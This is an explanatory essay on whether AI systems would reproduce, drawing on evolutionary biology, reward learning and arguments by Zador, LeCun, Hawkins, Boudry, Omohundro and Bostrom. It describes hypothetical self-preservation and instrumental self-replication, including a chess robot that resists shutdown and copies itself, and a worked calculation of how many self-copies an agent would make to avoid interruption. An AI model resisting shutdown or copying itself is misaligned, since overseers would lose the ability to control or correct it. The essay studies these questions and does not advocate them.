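# Would machines have a reason to reproduce? Evolution, drives and the claim that machines will succeed humanity

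## How living things reproduce and how AI systems are made

Living things produce more of their own kind, whereas machines so far exist because people build them. People have long asked whether machines might one day reproduce on their own and displace humanity by doing so. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*. A common reply is that machines would have no reason to reproduce, because animals have hunger, fear and sexual desire as a result of evolution, and machines did not evolve. Judging that reply requires some biology, some knowledge of how engineers make an AI system, and care with the word "reason".

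### Natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more copies become more common. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions, and most later writers on the subject start from them. The conditions are that individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), that different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and that offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes from one generation to the next.

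Lewontin's third condition at first required fitness itself to be heritable, so that parents with many descendants tended to have offspring with many descendants. He later required only that the varying trait be heritable. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* why the looser wording is better. If tall individuals in one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction after that.

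In 1977, for example, the rains failed on Daphne Major, a small Galápagos island where Peter and Rosemary Grant had been studying finches since 1973. Grant and Grant (2004), in *Evolution of Darwin's finches*, report that 85 per cent of the medium ground finches died. The birds ate the small seeds first, which left mostly the large, hard seeds of a plant called *Tribulus*. Only finches with big, deep beaks could open them.

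Stratton (2008), in *The Evolution of Phenotypes*, a teaching chapter, gives figures for each condition. Beaks varied from under 7 millimetres deep to over 11. Survival varied with them: of 186 birds with beaks between 8.0 and 8.9 millimetres, 10 lived through the drought, while of another 186 with beaks between 10.0 and 10.9 millimetres, 43 did. As for heredity, each extra millimetre in the parents' average beak depth went with an extra 0.78 millimetres in their young. Biologists call that slope the heritability, and a formula from plant and animal breeding uses it to predict the result of selection:

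R = h² × S

S is the average of the birds that survived to breed minus the average of the whole population before the drought, h² is the heritability, and R is the change in the next generation. The population averaged 9.31 millimetres and the survivors 9.84, so S is 0.53. Multiplying S by the heritability, 0.78, gives a change of 0.41 and a predicted average of 9.72 millimetres. The young that hatched in 1978 averaged 9.70.

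No finch was trying to have a deeper beak or deeper-beaked chicks, and the process was not heading toward any particular beak size. In 1983, an exceptionally wet year, the *Tribulus* plants were smothered, small seeds became plentiful, and small-beaked birds did better than large-beaked ones.

Lewontin's conditions are very general because they specify no mechanism of inheritance and no particular cause of success. They don't require competition for scarce food either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection is already under way. Lewontin also describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and some of these took over the mixture. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying,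 the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, if the ingredients lasted, one original molecule would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, and one mutant would become well over a million.

Such an RNA molecule is a *replicator*, something whose structure is passed on in copies. Genes are the standard example, and a computer program can also be one. The finch itself is not quite a replicator, because each chick mixes the genes of two parents and duplicates neither. Richard Dawkins called the body that carries the genes a "vehicle", and its success or failure decides how many copies they leave. David Hull used a near equivalent, "interactor", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can work without replicators, as long as offspring resemble their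 parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

An animal's behaviour can have two correct explanations. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) distinguishes *proximate* explanations, which describe how a behaviour works, from *ultimate* explanations, which describe why it exists. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961) used the example of a warbler that left its summer home in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made its body ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that selection over thousands of generations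 had given them a genetic make-up that responds to such signals.

Eating sugar shows how proximate and ultimate causes differ. The proximate cause is a receptor on the tongue, built in most mammals from two proteins, and the liking that follows when sugar triggers it. The usual ultimate explanation is that a taste for sweetness led ancestral animals to food rich in calories. Cats, which are strict meat-eaters, offer a check on this explanation. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports that in cats the gene for one of the two proteins is broken, with a stretch of 247 DNA letters missing. A tiger and a cheetah had the same gap. The gene has also gathered other faults, which suggests that selection no longer maintains it. Several other strict meat-eaters lost the gene independently, according to *Functional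 Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)*, presumably because an animal that lives on meat gains nothing by finding sugar. Birds lost it too, but hummingbirds, which live on nectar, detect sugar with a receptor that in other animals responds to amino acids, so a different mechanism now serves much the same function.

Drives and pleasures are proximate causes. A *drive* is a built-in motive, such as hunger or sexual desire, that an animal acts on without working out what it is for. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James wrote that a man at dinner hardly ever thinks of the meal's usefulness: "He eats because the food tastes good and makes him want more." James thought that a fly, likewise, can lay her eggs on carrion without knowing anything about the maggots that will hatch. Sexual desire works the same way in animals that have it,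 though plants and bacteria reproduce without it. Desire and pleasure lead animals to mate, and the ultimate cause is that ancestors with such desires left more descendants.

James thought that instinct can stop being blind. A hen that has already hatched one brood probably expects chicks the second time she sits, and this expectation can add to her urge to sit. So an animal with a memory can come to act partly for a result that did not motivate it the first time.

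Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would drop Mayr's term "ultimate cause" because it has come to mean both the history of a trait and its adaptive function. His complaint is fair, but the term causes less confusion if we use it only for the history, as Mayr mostly intended, and use "function" for the trait's adaptive role.

### How developers make a language model

Much of the present debate about AI concerns *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a neural network, a very long series of simple calculations whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *model weights*. The weights start out random, so the model's output is random at first.

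In the first stage of training, developers run the network on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, and shifts all the weights by a small step. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text fluently, which it could not do without learning a great deal about the things people write about.

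A network that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so a second stage of training follows. Developers usually begin by training the model on examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and each attempt receives a score. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Engineers call the score a "reward", but this is a technical term for a number in a calculation, and whether the model enjoys anything is a separate question.

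Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes applies reasonably well to AI models. The proximate cause of a model's answer is its weights together with the input text, and the nearest thing to an ultimate cause is the training that produced those weights. But training differs in kind from natural selection, because selection among finches acts on a population in which some birds die and others breed, while training usually alters a single network repeatedly.

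After training, developers test the model and decide whether to release it. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send questions over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Ordinary use does not change the weights, and a new version requires more training. Developers also build models into *agents*, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools such as a web browser or a command line.

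### What it takes to copy a model

"Copying" a model can mean several things, because a working AI system has three parts. The first is the weights, which are stored in a file. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, the file takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. The second is the software that loads the weights and does the calculations, along with any programs that give an agent its tools and instructions. The third is a computer with enough memory and processing power, which for a large model usually means several expensive specialised chips. An engineer who backs up the weights has copied a file that does nothing until somebody loads it. A company that serves millions of users runs many copies of the same weights at once, and starts or stops them as demand changes.

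In *AI self-replication*, an AI system places its own weights, and the software that runs them, on another computer and starts the copy. This differs from training a successor, because a new model has new weights, whereas a copied file is normally identical to the original. DNA copying is very accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters per generation in cells with a nucleus. They leave open whether variation among AI systems would come mainly from similar copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes.

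At present, people normally decide whether to copy an AI system. Engineers start the copies or set up software that starts them automatically. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can copy it, and the company cannot reverse this. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, observes that even where AI systems improve themselves without direct supervision, humans still choose which ones to develop and release. He compares this to farming. An animal is *domesticated* when humans control its reproduction and *feral* when it has escaped that control. House cats fall in between, since most of them roam and choose their own mates. Boudry considers AI systems firmly domesticated.

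### Three meanings of "a reason to reproduce"

Mayr warned that "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". "Reason" is ambiguous in the same way, and in discussing reproduction it helps to separate three meanings.

A reason can be a *motive*, something in the agent that moves it to act. A couple may have a motive to reproduce because they want a child for its own sake, or because they want something the child would bring, such as help working the land. Mayr was willing to speak of purpose in any individual that acts on a program, including a computer, but not in historical processes. So natural selection has no motives, however purposeful its products look.

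A reason can also be a *function*, meaning an effect that explains why a trait exists. Hens brood today because brooding hatched the eggs of earlier hens. If James is right, a hen on her first nest has no thought of chicks, so her brooding has a reproductive function but no reproductive motive. Similarly, sexual desire has the function of leading to offspring, even in people who use contraception to avoid having them. Functions can also come from a designer instead of natural selection, as a corkscrew's does.

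Finally, a reason can be merely a *cause*, meaning whatever makes the copying happen. When an engineer backs up a file of model weights, her command causes the new copy. Her motive is to avoid losing months of work, but the file is copied without having any motive of its own.

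## The argument that machines have no reason to reproduce

People who doubt that machines would reproduce usually mean that machines would have no motive to do so. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. Animals have drives that lead to reproduction because natural selection favoured ancestors with such drives.
2. Those drives work through appetite and pleasure.
3. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, and they have no appetites or pleasures.
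4. Intelligence alone supplies no goals.
5. Therefore an AI system, however intelligent, would not seek to reproduce unless somebody gave it that aim.

The conclusion needs its last clause because nobody disputes that a programmer can write a program that copies itself. The argument also depends on an assumption its proponents seldom state, that a motive to reproduce could come only from evolved drives, intelligence itself or deliberate design. If a motive could arise in some other way, all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

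No author cited below defends every step of the argument. Most were writing about whether machines would want to survive or dominate people, and said less about reproduction.

### Intelligence without drives

The best-known version of the argument is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They were answering the fear that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive and end up ruling humanity. They argued that intelligence does not create an urge to dominate, any more than horns do. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", they wrote, and so did not need to evolve a survival instinct.

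The essay does not discuss machines that copy themselves, but its argument that machines never evolved an instinct to survive extends easily to an instinct to reproduce.

Zador and LeCun get one detail wrong when they write that natural intelligence evolved because it helped the survival and propagation of the species, and that "these goals are hardwired as instincts" in even the simplest organisms. Deep beaks spread among the finches of Daphne Major because deep-beaked birds outbred others of their own species, not because the species benefited. Propagation itself is not the built-in goal either. James's fly has an urge to lay eggs on carrion but, as far as anyone knows, no aim of having descendants. If anything, this correction helps the argument, because if most animals have no general goal of reproducing, it would be odd to expect one in a machine by default.

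Zador and LeCun point to other clever animals as evidence that intelligence does not itself produce an urge to dominate. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Animals of similar intelligence can therefore differ greatly in their urge to dominate.

Nobody can make the same comparison for reproduction. Every intelligent species that biologists can study reproduces, because a species that did not would have died out. The nearest substitute is to compare individuals. Many intelligent people don't want children, and most worker honeybees, which can remember where flowers are and direct other bees to them, raise their mother's offspring and have none of their own. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee a wish to reproduce. Because all animals have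 drives, studying them cannot show whether intelligence could produce such a wish in a being that started with none.

Pinker (2015), a psychologist, rests his argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* on a definition of intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which implies that the goal comes from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He writes that a device that predicts epidemics need not be designed to attract a mate or avoid rotten meat. He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. Pinker also thought AI was advancing so slowly that engineers would have ample time to add safeguards. His argument about goals does not depend on that forecast, which has proved poor.

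The definition is sensible, but although it excludes goals from intelligence, we cannot infer from it which goals a particular intelligent machine will have. A navigation program has no destination until a driver enters one, but a language model acquires its abilities and tendencies together, from the same text and training, and its developers cannot simply leave the tendencies out.

### Hawkins on intelligence and self-replication

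Jeff Hawkins has written more directly about copying than the others. He created the PalmPilot, an early hand-held computer, and later co-founded the neuroscience company Numenta. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reports that he said in a talk that AI is not inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is. He made the same distinction in a 2015 essay for the technology site Recode, *The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us*.

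In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that replication, motivation and intelligence are separate things. He defines intelligence as the capacity to build an internal model of how the world works. He compares this model to a map, which can show how to get somewhere but doesn't supply a wish to go there. In his account, wishes come from evolutionarily older parts of the brain, while the model is in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. A machine that worked like the neocortex alone, he reasons, would have the model without the wishes. Hawkins concludes that intelligent machines will have neither the ability nor the desire to self-replicate "unless humans go to great lengths to make it so".

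Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptilian Inside*, reject the idea that evolution added a rational layer on top of an older emotional brain. But Hawkins needs only the claim that a machine could have a model of the world without an animal's drives, which doesn't depend on where those drives are in the human brain.

His claim about ability is weaker. The same book explains that people will easily copy intelligent machines. They could train one construction robot for Mars, perhaps over several years, and then transfer its learned connections into a dozen identical robots. Hawkins thinks it would be hard for a machine to do all this without help. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence* (2021), he said that self-replication means that nothing takes part except the thing replicating. A factory that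 built factories would have to find its own raw materials and energy and run a whole supply chain, and he expected nobody to achieve that in the next hundred years.

Hawkins may be right about factories. But an AI system that copied itself onto somebody else's computer would not need to build a computer, because people have already built so many. Under Hawkins's strict definition, this would not be self-replication. Yet his favourite example of a dangerous self-replicator is the virus, which uses the machinery of the cell it enters instead of building its own.

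### Boudry on two kinds of goal

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the debate is confused because the word "goal" happens to be used for two different things. Evolved creatures, he writes, have bundles of non-negotiable drives that stay the same across contexts and are tied to a coherent self and a deep impulse to preserve it. Digital systems, in his view, have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. He writes that without a request, a language model will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

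The contrast is useful for comparing a chatbot with a human being, but it doesn't fit most animals that reproduce. A fly's urge to lay eggs is narrow and short-sighted, and nobody has shown that a fly has a coherent sense of self. Evolved drives also change with context, since a well-fed animal stops looking for food. So an AI system could fall entirely on Boudry's "programmed" side and still resemble many living things that reproduce. His remark about sitting impassively is true of a chatbot that waits for a question, but less true of an agent, which may keep acting for hours after one instruction.

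Boudry has a better argument, based on interests. A moth does not know that its wing markings deceive birds, but Boudry thinks it is fair to call this deception because moths whose markings fooled more birds left more copies of their genes. He argues that a deployed language model is not in such a feedback loop, since its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. He concludes that its apparent deception, like an AI's declaration of undying love, imitates behaviour that people engage in for their own reasons.

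This argument explains the difference between animals and machines by their history of copying rather than by feelings, which is an improvement. But its conclusion depends on how people currently manage AI systems, which could change. Boudry accepts this and endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, arguing that everyone knows what self-replicating machinery can do after a few million generations of competition.

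Boudry's essay also reports a disagreement about whether AI systems have drives. Séb Krier of Google had criticised the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, for assuming that advanced AI must be a unified entity with its own drives. The group replied that engineers at the leading laboratories talk about their models' motivations because this helps them predict what the models will do. Boudry thinks this reply misses Krier's point, which was about whether any one system's tendencies are coherent enough to make it a single agent. But a single stable tendency to make copies would count as a motive to reproduce, even in a system that was not a unified agent.

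### Reproduction without pleasure

None of these writers relies on pleasure, although Hawkins mentions emotions. Pleasure is more prominent in everyday versions of the argument, which hold roughly that animals reproduce because sex feels good, that nothing feels good to a machine, and that a machine therefore would not reproduce.

This is mistaken as a general account of reproduction. Bacteria reproduce by dividing in two, which *Escherichia coli* can do about every twenty minutes in good conditions. It has no nervous system and no known capacity for pleasure. A virus has no metabolism of its own, and the cell it infects produces more viruses. Many plants flower when the nights reach a certain length, and common dandelions often set seed without fertilisation. Since bacteria alone vastly outnumber animals, most reproduction on Earth happens without any known pleasure.

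Animals with brains do have drives, but these aim at things that accompany reproduction and seldom at reproduction itself. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny with rows of small bumps, rather like a female's wing covers. Similarly, a pair of reed warblers will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much larger than they are, because they respond to a gaping mouth and insistent begging calls in their nest. Neither species needs a concept of offspring to reproduce. An urge that responds to the right cues is enough, as long as the cues are usually reliable.

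No one knows whether the beetle enjoys any of this. The evidence is better for rats, and it shows that the urge to get something and the enjoyment of it are separate processes even in an animal that seems to feel pleasure.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

The evidence comes mostly from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues. They used an animal's facial reactions to measure enjoyment separately from how hard it worked for food. Rats given something sweet lick rhythmically and stick out their tongues, and human babies do much the same. Rats given something bitter gape and shake their heads. The researchers ran a small amount of liquid through a thin tube into the rat's mouth, so that it tasted the liquid whether or not it wanted it. They filmed the rat and counted the movements.

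In the late 1980s, many scientists regarded dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, as the brain's pleasure chemical. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) tested this by injecting rats with a toxin that destroys the cells that make dopamine. The rats stopped eating and drinking, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them by tube. But when sugar water reached their tongues, they made as many of the movements that signal enjoyment as healthy rats did, which would not be expected if dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, reported the same result in rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They called what the rats had lost "wanting" and what remained "liking", using quotation marks to show that they were measuring behaviour and brain processes,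 which may or may not come with conscious feelings.

Raising dopamine also separates wanting from liking. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice that had about 70 per cent more dopamine than usual in the gaps between brain cells. The mutants ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses and distractions than normal mice, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment when they tasted it.

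In an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, the researchers squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage. The rats hated it and learned to retreat from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that put them into a state of severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced, and presented the lever again without any salt. The rats went straight to the lever and sniffed and nibbled it. They could not have been seeking a pleasure they remembered, because the salt had only ever disgusted them.

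These experiments concern food, and applying them to sex takes some inference. They also do not show that pleasure is useless, since animals normally like what they want, and liking something helps them learn to want it again. But they do weaken the argument about machines, because if a rat can want something without liking it, a machine that feels no pleasure might still have something like wants. A chess program, for example, presumably enjoys nothing but still selects the moves that lead to checkmate.

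### Contraception and falling birth rates

Pleasure can also continue while reproduction declines. The World Health Organization estimates that 874 million women used modern contraception in 2021. In the foreword to Hawkins's book, Richard Dawkins writes that if the older parts of the brain knew that contraception defeats the evolutionary purpose of sex, putting on a condom would be "unbearably painful". It isn't, because our ancestors' desire for sex evolved when sex regularly led to children, and there was no selection pressure for a safeguard against contraceptives.

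The effect on birth rates has been large. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, women now have about 2.3 children each on average, compared with about 5 in 1950. In a country with low child mortality, a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. South Korea's rate fell from about 6 in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023, according to World Bank and Korean government figures, and has risen only a little since. At 0.72, a hundred women and a hundred men would have 72 children and about 26 grandchildren. Koreans' capacity for sexual pleasure presumably did not fall in proportion.

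Contraception only partly explains why people have fewer children. When most children survive, parents need fewer births. People also marry later, and housing and schooling are expensive. Many people have fewer children than they say they would like. But all of these factors work through couples' decisions, and contraception lets couples act on those decisions without giving up sex.

Some people reproduce without the pleasure of sex. More than ten million children have been born through in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors combine eggs and sperm in a laboratory dish. The treatment is expensive and often unpleasant, and people go through it because they want a child.

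This supports the argument about machines by suggesting that a drive can be separated from its evolutionary function, and so that no general law requires intelligent beings to multiply. But it also shows that sexual appetite is not the only motive to reproduce. People who know where children come from can try to have them out of love, for an heir or for help in old age. Those wishes no doubt owe something to evolved feelings, but a couple who want a child to take over the farm have reasoned from a goal to a means, and such reasoning does not require a sexual appetite.

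Birth control may not keep birth rates down forever. If the desire for children is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants than people who merely enjoy sex, and selection will make the desire more common.

### Is reward a machine's pleasure?

Someone might object that machines do have a counterpart of pleasure, since developers train them with "rewards". To judge this, it helps to see what a reward does to a network's weights. In one of the simplest methods, the training program applies this rule after each attempt at a task:

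new θ = θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log p

Here θ is the network's weights, p is the probability the network gave to the attempt it made, R is the attempt's score, and b is a typical score for comparison. The term ∇ log p gives the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an attempt more likely if it scored better than usual and less likely if it scored worse.

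A network with a single weight, θ, shows this. Suppose it chooses between two buttons, A and B, and presses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Let θ start at 0, so that p is 0.5, and let α be 1 and b be 0.5. The network presses A and the score is 1. Since ∇ log p is 1 − p, or 0.5, θ rises by 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of pressing A next time rises to about 0.56. If the score had been 0, θ would have fallen by 0.25 and the probability would have fallen to about 0.44.

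A spreadsheet can do this sum, and few people would say that it feels pleasure when it does. A large language model has billions of weights instead of one, and it may differ from the spreadsheet in ways that matter for feeling. But the word "reward" and the arithmetic behind it apply to both, so they cannot settle whether the model feels pleasure. Someone can deny that machines have an animal's drives and still think they could have experiences, as Hawkins does when he expects some future machines to be conscious. It is a reasonable guess that current AI systems have no pleasures, but nobody has a test that would confirm it.

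Research on dopamine is another reason to be cautious about the comparison. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed that the firing of dopamine cells in monkeys closely matches the difference between expected and received reward, a quantity used in reinforcement learning. The cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal instead, and their activity dropped if the juice failed to come. So the brain's closest known match to a machine's reward calculation involves dopamine, yet Berridge's rats still enjoyed sugar after losing almost all their dopamine. Scientists disagree about how far dopamine serves learning and how far it serves "wanting", but neither is the same as pleasure.

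In his foreword, Dawkins asks why pain has to hurt. An engineer who wanted an animal to avoid hot embers might install a painless flag in its brain that went up after a burn and meant "don't do that again". Dawkins suspects that animals evolved real pain because reasoning in the brain would override a mere flag whenever it conflicted with the animal's other plans. The reward in machine learning is much like the flag, but a network cannot override it, because the training program changes the weights directly once an attempt is scored. If Dawkins is right, this kind of training lacks the pressure that made pain painful in animals. But his explanation is a conjecture, and a machine could still have feelings that its training did not require.

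A trained model also need not have reward as its goal. Turner (2022) points out in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that training uses reward to shape a network, which may end up pursuing something quite different. In a typical setup, the network never receives the score as an input. After release, the scoring stops and the model goes on behaving as before, whereas a rat that has learned to press a lever for food eventually gives up when the food stops coming.

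In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward by touching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the far right. It had learned to go right, which had worked just as well as seeking the coin during training. A model might also learn to aim for a high score, particularly if it has read about how developers train models. The goal a model acquires depends on the details of its training, and its developers may not know what that goal is.

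This experiment gives some support to people who doubt that machines have an appetite for reward. It also undermines the assumption that a machine's motives must come from evolution, intelligence or deliberate design. Hawkins writes that designers have to go out of their way "to design in motivations", but the tendency to run right in the coin game arose because its designers rewarded something else that happened to go with it.

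### From no drive to no copies

Proponents are right that natural selection produced animals' reproductive drives, though not for the good of the species. They are also right that intelligence alone supplies no goals and that AI systems lack an animal's evolutionary history, although these systems learn from text written by people who have one. The premise about pleasure is false of most living things and only partly true of the rest, so proponents would do better to leave it out.

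The argument still gives a good reason not to expect a machine to have an animal's urge to breed. It doesn't justify expecting that no machine will ever seek to make copies, because the absence of the usual cause doesn't rule out another. Hummingbirds lack the usual sugar receptor, so the same reasoning would imply that they can't taste sugar, but they taste it with a different receptor.

Training that goes slightly wrong, as in the coin game, is one possible cause. A machine might also copy itself because the copies would help with some other task. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar argument about survival. He told Quanta Magazine, in *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will see a need to survive. His argument doesn't depend on the agent having an instinct, so Zador and LeCun's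 point about natural selection does not answer it.

People may also have their own motive for building machines that reproduce. Lex Fridman suggested to Hawkins that businesses would be tempted to build self-reproducing machines for profit. Hawkins replied that society would have to regulate such machines, and that people should never create a self-replicating system.

Finally, things can copy themselves without any motive, and the best example comes from Hawkins's own book. He considers the objection that Europeans with superior technology destroyed indigenous societies that had felt secure, and that intelligent machines might do the same to us. He answers that the largest loss of indigenous life came from introduced diseases, which he describes as the work of "simple organisms with a drive to multiply". He means this to show that intelligence was not to blame, and to some extent it does.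 But the smallpox virus multiplied because cells copied its structure and it could pass from one person to the next, which required no drive in the sense of a built-in motive.

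## When copying itself would serve a machine's goals

A machine might copy itself as a means to something else, as a couple might have a child to take over the farm. Philosophers call a goal *final* if an agent pursues it for its own sake and *instrumental* if the agent pursues it only as a means. If copies are useful for a great many final goals, a machine could acquire a motive to copy itself without evolved drives or a designer who asked for copies. This reply is compatible with the claim that intelligence supplies no goals, since a machine that has a goal, from whatever source, may use its intelligence to work out that copies would serve it.

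### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave an early and influential version of this reply in *The Basic AI Drives*. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He wrote that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off and would try to break into other machines, "make copies of itself" and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

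In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gave the reasoning for each case in one sentence. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. If it can play more chess by making copies of itself, it should try to make them. Evolution obviously rewards reproduction, he added, but these drives "are not restricted to systems that have evolved". If he is right, he had already answered the point Zador and LeCun made about natural selection three years later.

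Copies could help the robot as insurance and as extra labour, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions both. If copies run in different places, losing one matters less. Several copies may also achieve more than one, though Omohundro notes that this depends on exactly how the goal is stated. A copy's games count as much as the robot's own if the goal is for the world to contain as much good chess as possible. But if the goal is for this particular robot to win games, a copy's victories don't count, and the copy may compete with the robot for opponents.

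Omohundro's robot has narrower goals than most real systems would. It values only chess, and it maximises *expected utility*. For each action, it scores every possible outcome by how desirable it is, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defended the assumption that the robot maximises expected utility with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could waste time and energy driving in circles, and other people could exploit the inconsistency. Omohundro expected that a machine able to redesign itself would remove faults of this kind.

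### Bostrom on duplicates and probes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defends two claims. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Pinker and Hawkins would presumably agree. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some things would be useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The things he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

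Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these tendencies. He observes that almost everyone with an income has a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. He has a point. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, which covers filing tax returns as well as hunger. But hunger needs no reasoning, while the chess robot copies itself only because it has worked out that copies would serve its goal.

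Copying is not on Bostrom's list. He writes that software that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to protect any particular running instance, because a duplicate with the same goal can carry on. But he also expects a very capable agent to use spare resources for backup systems, and to send out self-replicating spacecraft to gather more resources. Once it had built and launched one successful probe, the probe's descendants could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe. Such probes need not contain the agent's own mind, so a machine could have a reason to build replicators without having a reason to copy itself.

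Bostrom makes his boldest predictions about an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals. He concedes that expansion may not be worth the resources for an agent that lacks an efficient way to do it, and that competitors may already have taken what the agent wants.

### The interrupted task

Neither writer works out how many copies an agent would want. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent, that failing is worth nothing, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that something will interrupt it before it finishes. On its own, it can expect 90. If it starts an independent copy that can finish the task alone, both must stop for the task to fail, and the chance of that is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. The copy is worth 9. A second copy lowers the chance of failure to 0.1 per cent and is worth only 0.9. With a cost of 2 for each copy, the sums come out like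 this:

| Copies | Chance that all stop | Expected value of the task | Cost of copies | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 1% | 99 | 2 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 99.9 | 4 | 95.9 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 99.99 | 6 | 93.99 |

The agent does best by making one copy and stopping. In general, the net value with n copies is

V(n) = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(n+1)) − 2n

and each extra copy is worth a tenth of the one before. Much cheaper copies would not change the picture a great deal. If each cost 0.01 instead of 2, the agent would make three.

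The copies must also fail independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a power cut that stops every copy, and separate faults bring each one's total risk to 10 per cent. Making one copy then raises the expected value of the task only to about 94.7, and no number of copies can raise it above 95. Omohundro therefore expects a system that copies itself for protection to spread the copies out.

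However, the agent in this example stops copying itself only because copies take resources, not because its task is modest. If they took none, it would have no reason to stop. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent with the seemingly modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and keep checking for as long as it had nothing better to do.

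### Agents and replicators

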